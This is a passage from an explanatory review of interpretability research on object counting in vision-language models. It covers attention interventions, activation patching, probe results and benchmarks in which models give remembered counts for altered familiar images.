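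Better overlap did not reliably come with better counting either. When the objects had textures, more detailed prompts moved the gradient-weighted maps towards the objects. Yet with the most detailed prompt, the accuracy of Kimi-VL-A3B, another open model, fell from 27.2% to 23.0%, and its average relative error rose from 7.6% to 17.4%.

To test whether attention affects the count, Sengupta and colleagues multiplied the weights while the models were running. In some versions they used outlines of the objects, doubling the attention on object patches and halving it on the background. In others they raised or lowered attention to the whole image, without using the objects' positions. These are the shares of exactly correct counts on images with textured backgrounds:

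| Change to attention | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Kimi-VL-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 19% | 32% |
| Towards objects, early layers | 36% | 19% | 29% |
| Towards objects, middle layers | 10% | 18% | 24% |
| Towards objects, late layers | 35% | 19% | 30% |
| Towards the whole image, increasing through the layers | 37% | 19% | 26% |
| Towards the whole image, decreasing through the layers | 37% | 20% | 20% |

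The table doesn't support the study's conclusion that knowing where the objects are is critical to a successful intervention. For Qwen3-VL-8B, two opposite adjustments that ignored the objects' positions both reached 37%, slightly above the best result for shifting attention towards the objects. Kimi-VL-A3B got worse with every change.

The team also tried the changes on photographs from FSC-147, the standard dataset for text-prompted counters. Shifting attention in late layers towards the objects raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy from 22% to 26%. The reported percentages are consistent with a set of about 50 photographs, so the gain may be two more photographs counted correctly.

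The clearest effect is the drop from 33% to 10% when Qwen3-VL-8B's middle layers attended more to the objects. Attention in those layers clearly affects this model's count, but concentrating it on the objects made the counting worse. The change may have disrupted the balance of attention between objects and background that the later layers had learned to use.

### Following the count with activation patching

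Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another to test what the answer depends on. In *Counting Circuits* (March 2026), Che, Xue and colleagues used it to find out where Qwen2.5-VL-7B holds the information that determines its count.

They first measured how well the model counts from one to ten objects:

| Images | Exactly right | Within one |
|---|---|---|
| Black dots on white | 76.12% | 96.21% |
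| Coloured polygons on white | 53.74% | 82.27% |
| Realistic generated pictures of animals, cars and people | 73.48% | 91.01% |

The patching experiment used 100 pairs of dot images. The two images in a pair had the same layout but different numbers of dots, for example three and five. The procedure for each pair was:

1. Run the model on the image with five dots and save the internal values of every token after each layer.
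2. Run it on the image with three dots, but at one chosen layer replace the values of one group of tokens with the saved ones.
3. Check whether the answer changes from "three" to "five".

The overwrite rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes. Che and colleagues repeated the procedure for every layer and for six groups of tokens, including all the image tokens, the user's instruction and the last prompt token, which is part of a marker that opens the model's turn.

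Before layer 15, replacing the image tokens usually changed the answer. From layer 15 onwards, their influence dropped sharply, while the last prompt token's influence rose to a peak at layer 23. Replacing the instruction made almost no difference at any layer. The information that determines the count therefore starts in the image tokens and moves to the last prompt token, mostly between layers 15 and 22. Qwen3-VL-8B and another recent model, InternVL3.5-8B, showed the same pattern. In the older LLaVA-1.5-7B, the image tokens also lost their influence, but the last prompt token did not become the main influence instead.

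An attention map from layer 25 can therefore miss the source of the count. By then the last prompt token already holds the information, and the model can answer correctly without attending to the image tokens again. An average over all layers includes those where the information moves to the last prompt token, but mixes them with many where attention to the image has little effect on the count.

The high overwrite rate in the earliest layers is expected. The image enters the language model only through the image tokens, so replacing all of them at the start is the same as giving the model the other image. The informative result is the layer at which replacing them stops changing the answer.

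The experiment also doesn't separate number from area. All the dots were the same size, so replacing the image tokens transferred both.

### Important heads with unimpressive maps

Che and colleagues then patched the output of one head at a time and measured how much this changed the difference between the scores for the two possible answers. They classed a head as important if the change was above 0.05. Of the 784 heads, 43 (5.5%) passed this threshold. An attention map averaged over all the heads in every layer therefore comes mostly from heads with little measured effect on the count.

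The important heads also differ greatly in how much they attend to the image. In this table, a head's name gives its layer and its number within the layer:

| Head | Importance | Attention on the image | Share of image attention on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| L26H26 | 0.801 | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| L26H25 | 0.716 | 31.4% | 2.3% |
| L18H10 | 0.521 | 93.7% | 12.9% |
| L19H17 | 0.098 | 94.2% | 48.1% |

The most important head, L26H26, hardly attends to the image. Of the 20 most important heads, L19H17 concentrates most strongly on the objects, so its map would probably look the most convincing, but it is about an eighth as important as L26H26.

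The team explains the difference using a tool that translates each head's output into words. Heads such as L19H23 attend to the image and output number words, so they seem to carry information from the image into the text. L26H26 and its neighbours seem to gather number information that earlier heads have transferred. The word closest to L26H26's output was the correct number 55% of the time, compared with 77% for L26H25.

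Patching one head at a time, like erasing leaf centres and stalks separately, can miss parts that can substitute for each other. The 43 heads are therefore only those with a measurable effect when patched alone.

### Readable information that the model may not use

A common alternative to patching is a linear probe, a simple model that predicts the count from a network's internal values. Che and colleagues warn that probes are unreliable on simple synthetic images, where a probe can be over 99% accurate before the language model has processed anything.

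This is easy to see with identical dots. If every dot token has the value *v*₁ and every blank token has the value *v*₀, the sum over all *T* image tokens is

*T* × *v*₀ + *N* × (*v*₁ − *v*₀)

The sum is a linear function of *N*, so a linear probe can recover the count from it. The probe does the adding, so its success doesn't show whether the language model does too. The probe would also fail if the dots changed size, because it measures area.

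The team used a more careful probe, which averaged only the tokens on the objects, so that adding more identical tokens would not change its input. It predicted the count poorly in the early layers and much better between layers 15 and 23. They present this as confirmation of the patching results, but the count became easiest to read from the image tokens in the same layers where replacing those tokens stopped changing the answer. Some of what the probe read may therefore have appeared too late to affect the answer.

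### Diffuse attention and the right answer

Che and colleagues used their findings to train the models further on 8,000 images of dots and polygons. Part of the training objective rewarded the models for concentrating the attention in selected layers on the objects. They also sharpened the attention of the important heads by multiplying those heads' scores before the softmax.

For one image of six dots, they printed attention maps from Qwen2.5-VL-7B before and after this training. The original model's attention was more diffuse, with weak peaks, while the tuned model's had sharp peaks on the dots. Both models correctly answered six. In another example, with five polygons, the original model's attention was also diffuse and it wrongly answered four, while the tuned model answered correctly. Diffuse attention therefore did not always accompany a wrong count, though the polygon example alone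 might suggest that it causes miscounting.

As with heatmap regulation, the sharper maps are also weak evidence of what the tuned model learned, because the training rewarded them directly.

The tuned model did count better on pictures unlike its training images. These are Qwen2.5-VL-7B's scores as the team added each part of the method, including results for PixMo-Count, a set of real photographs:

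| Training | Realistic generated pictures | PixMo-Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.48% | 58.79% |
| Ordinary training on counts | 79.78% | 61.67% |
| With the attention target | 82.34% | 63.32% |
| With sharpened heads as well | 84.83% | 64.15% |

The average gain on these two benchmarks was 8.36 percentage points. More than half of it (4.59 points) came from ordinary training on counts, and the attention target added about 2.1. On a third benchmark, CountBenchQA, accuracy rose by only 1.64 points, from 80.44% to 82.08%.

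The team also tested Qwen3-VL-8B on larger numbers. After training on 1 to 10 dots, its accuracy rose from 35.00% to 48.16% on images with 11 to 20 dots and from 10.42% to 18.27% on images with 21 to 30. The improvement extended beyond the trained range, but the model still miscounted most images with more than 10 dots.

### Counts given from memory

A model can answer "four" when asked how many legs the dog in a photograph has just by recognising the dog, but it has to get the number of dots on a white canvas from the image.

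Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, separated the two by altering familiar things. They generated pictures of 23 birds with three legs and 68 mammals with five. They also changed logos, flags, chessboards and other game boards, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They tested five models current in spring 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

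All five models were right about every unaltered picture. On the animals with an extra leg, their average accuracy was 2.12%. Across all seven kinds of altered image it was 17.05%, and 75.70% of the answers were the usual ones that the team had predicted. The 17.05% overstates how well the models count, because one of the seven tasks consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, on which they scored 50.87%. Without that task, the average is 11.4%.

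Vo and colleagues also found that a linear probe could read the number of legs from vision encoders with 95.26% accuracy. They take this as a sign that the encoders capture the extra leg and that the language model's learned associations override it. The five commercial models don't expose their encoders, so the probe must have used other models. A model may also not use the information that a probe can read from its encoder. More directly, removing the backgrounds or changing them substantially raised the five models' accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%, so the backgrounds contributed to the wrong answers.

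An attention map with bright patches on all of an animal's legs would not show that the model had counted them. Legs help to identify an animal, and the word "legs" in the question may draw attention to them whether or not the model uses their number. A model that recognises a dog and recalls that dogs have four legs could produce the same map as one that counts the legs, and both would answer correctly for an ordinary dog. Their answers would differ for a picture of the same dog with five legs, which distinguishes the two models without a map.

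### Results from 2026

Newer models still make this mistake. In *CounterCount*, Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) built 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in the number of a familiar part, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They first posted the study in May 2026 and later added models released over the summer, so the scores below date from about September 2026.

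Sixteen models answered multiple-choice questions with four options. Their average accuracy was 91.6% on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. The majority answer among 25 people who saw each picture for a few seconds was correct for 98.9% of the normal pictures and 97.5% of the altered ones. The models gave the usual number for 39.1% of the altered pictures and some other wrong number for 11.4%.

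Claude Sonnet 5 had the highest score on the normal pictures, at 96.9%, but scored 47.5% on the altered ones. Both Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna did worse on the altered pictures than the best open models, Gemma-4-31B (64.6%) and Qwen3.8-27B (62.1%). The study tested no other commercial models, and all these scores are with reasoning switched off, so they may understate what the strongest current systems can do. Switching reasoning on for four of the open models raised their accuracy on the altered pictures by an average of 3.8 points.

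These scores aren't directly comparable with those of Vo and colleagues, who asked for a number without offering options and usually changed the count by one. Some changes in *CounterCount* are much larger, such as giving a giraffe five heads.

Training on altered animals improves counting, but perhaps only for animals. *Beyond Perception Errors* (April 2026) tested two small Qwen2.5-VL models that scored 0% on the animals with an extra leg. After training on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals, they scored between 21.8% and 34.6%, depending on the model and the type of training. The improvement did not carry over reliably to the other altered objects.

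### Attention when the model falls back on memory

Alzahrani and colleagues measured how much attention the last token gave to the altered part of each picture. On average, this attention was 35.2% higher for right answers than for wrong ones in Qwen3-VL-8B, and 19.6% higher in Gemma-3-4B. The researchers conclude that the models have the evidence they need but attend to it too little.

The comparison may partly reflect differences between the pictures. Models gave the usual number for about two-thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22% to 36% of those with parts added. Where a leg is missing, there may be little left in the marked region to attract attention. Wrong answers would then coincide with low attention even if attention had no effect on the count. A map also can't highlight a missing leg, although the model must detect that the leg is missing to count correctly.

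Changing the attention is a better test. The team increased attention to the altered parts in selected heads of the 14 open models, tried 12 settings and kept the best one for each model. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose by an average of 3.3 points. This estimate is optimistic because it uses only the best settings, and it is still small next to the 42-point gap between normal and altered pictures. Too little attention therefore seems to explain only a small part of the failure, at least as far as this kind of adjustment can correct it.

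Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy slightly more, by 4.3 points, and warning the models that some images had unrealistic counts raised it by the same amount. The blurring made the animal harder to recognise but left its legs or ears as clear as before, which supports the idea that recognising the animal triggers the remembered number.

Activation patching could show where the evidence gets lost. An experimenter would run a model on a picture of a dog with five legs, save the image tokens from an early layer and copy them into a run on a picture of the same dog with four. If the model answers "four" to both pictures, the patch won't change its answer, but it might change the difference between its scores for "five" and "four". A clear shift towards "five" would mean that evidence of the extra leg affects the scores but the remembered number outweighs it. If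 the scores barely change, the evidence is either missing from the image tokens or lost in the later layers, and making the model attend more to the legs in its last few layers is unlikely to help.
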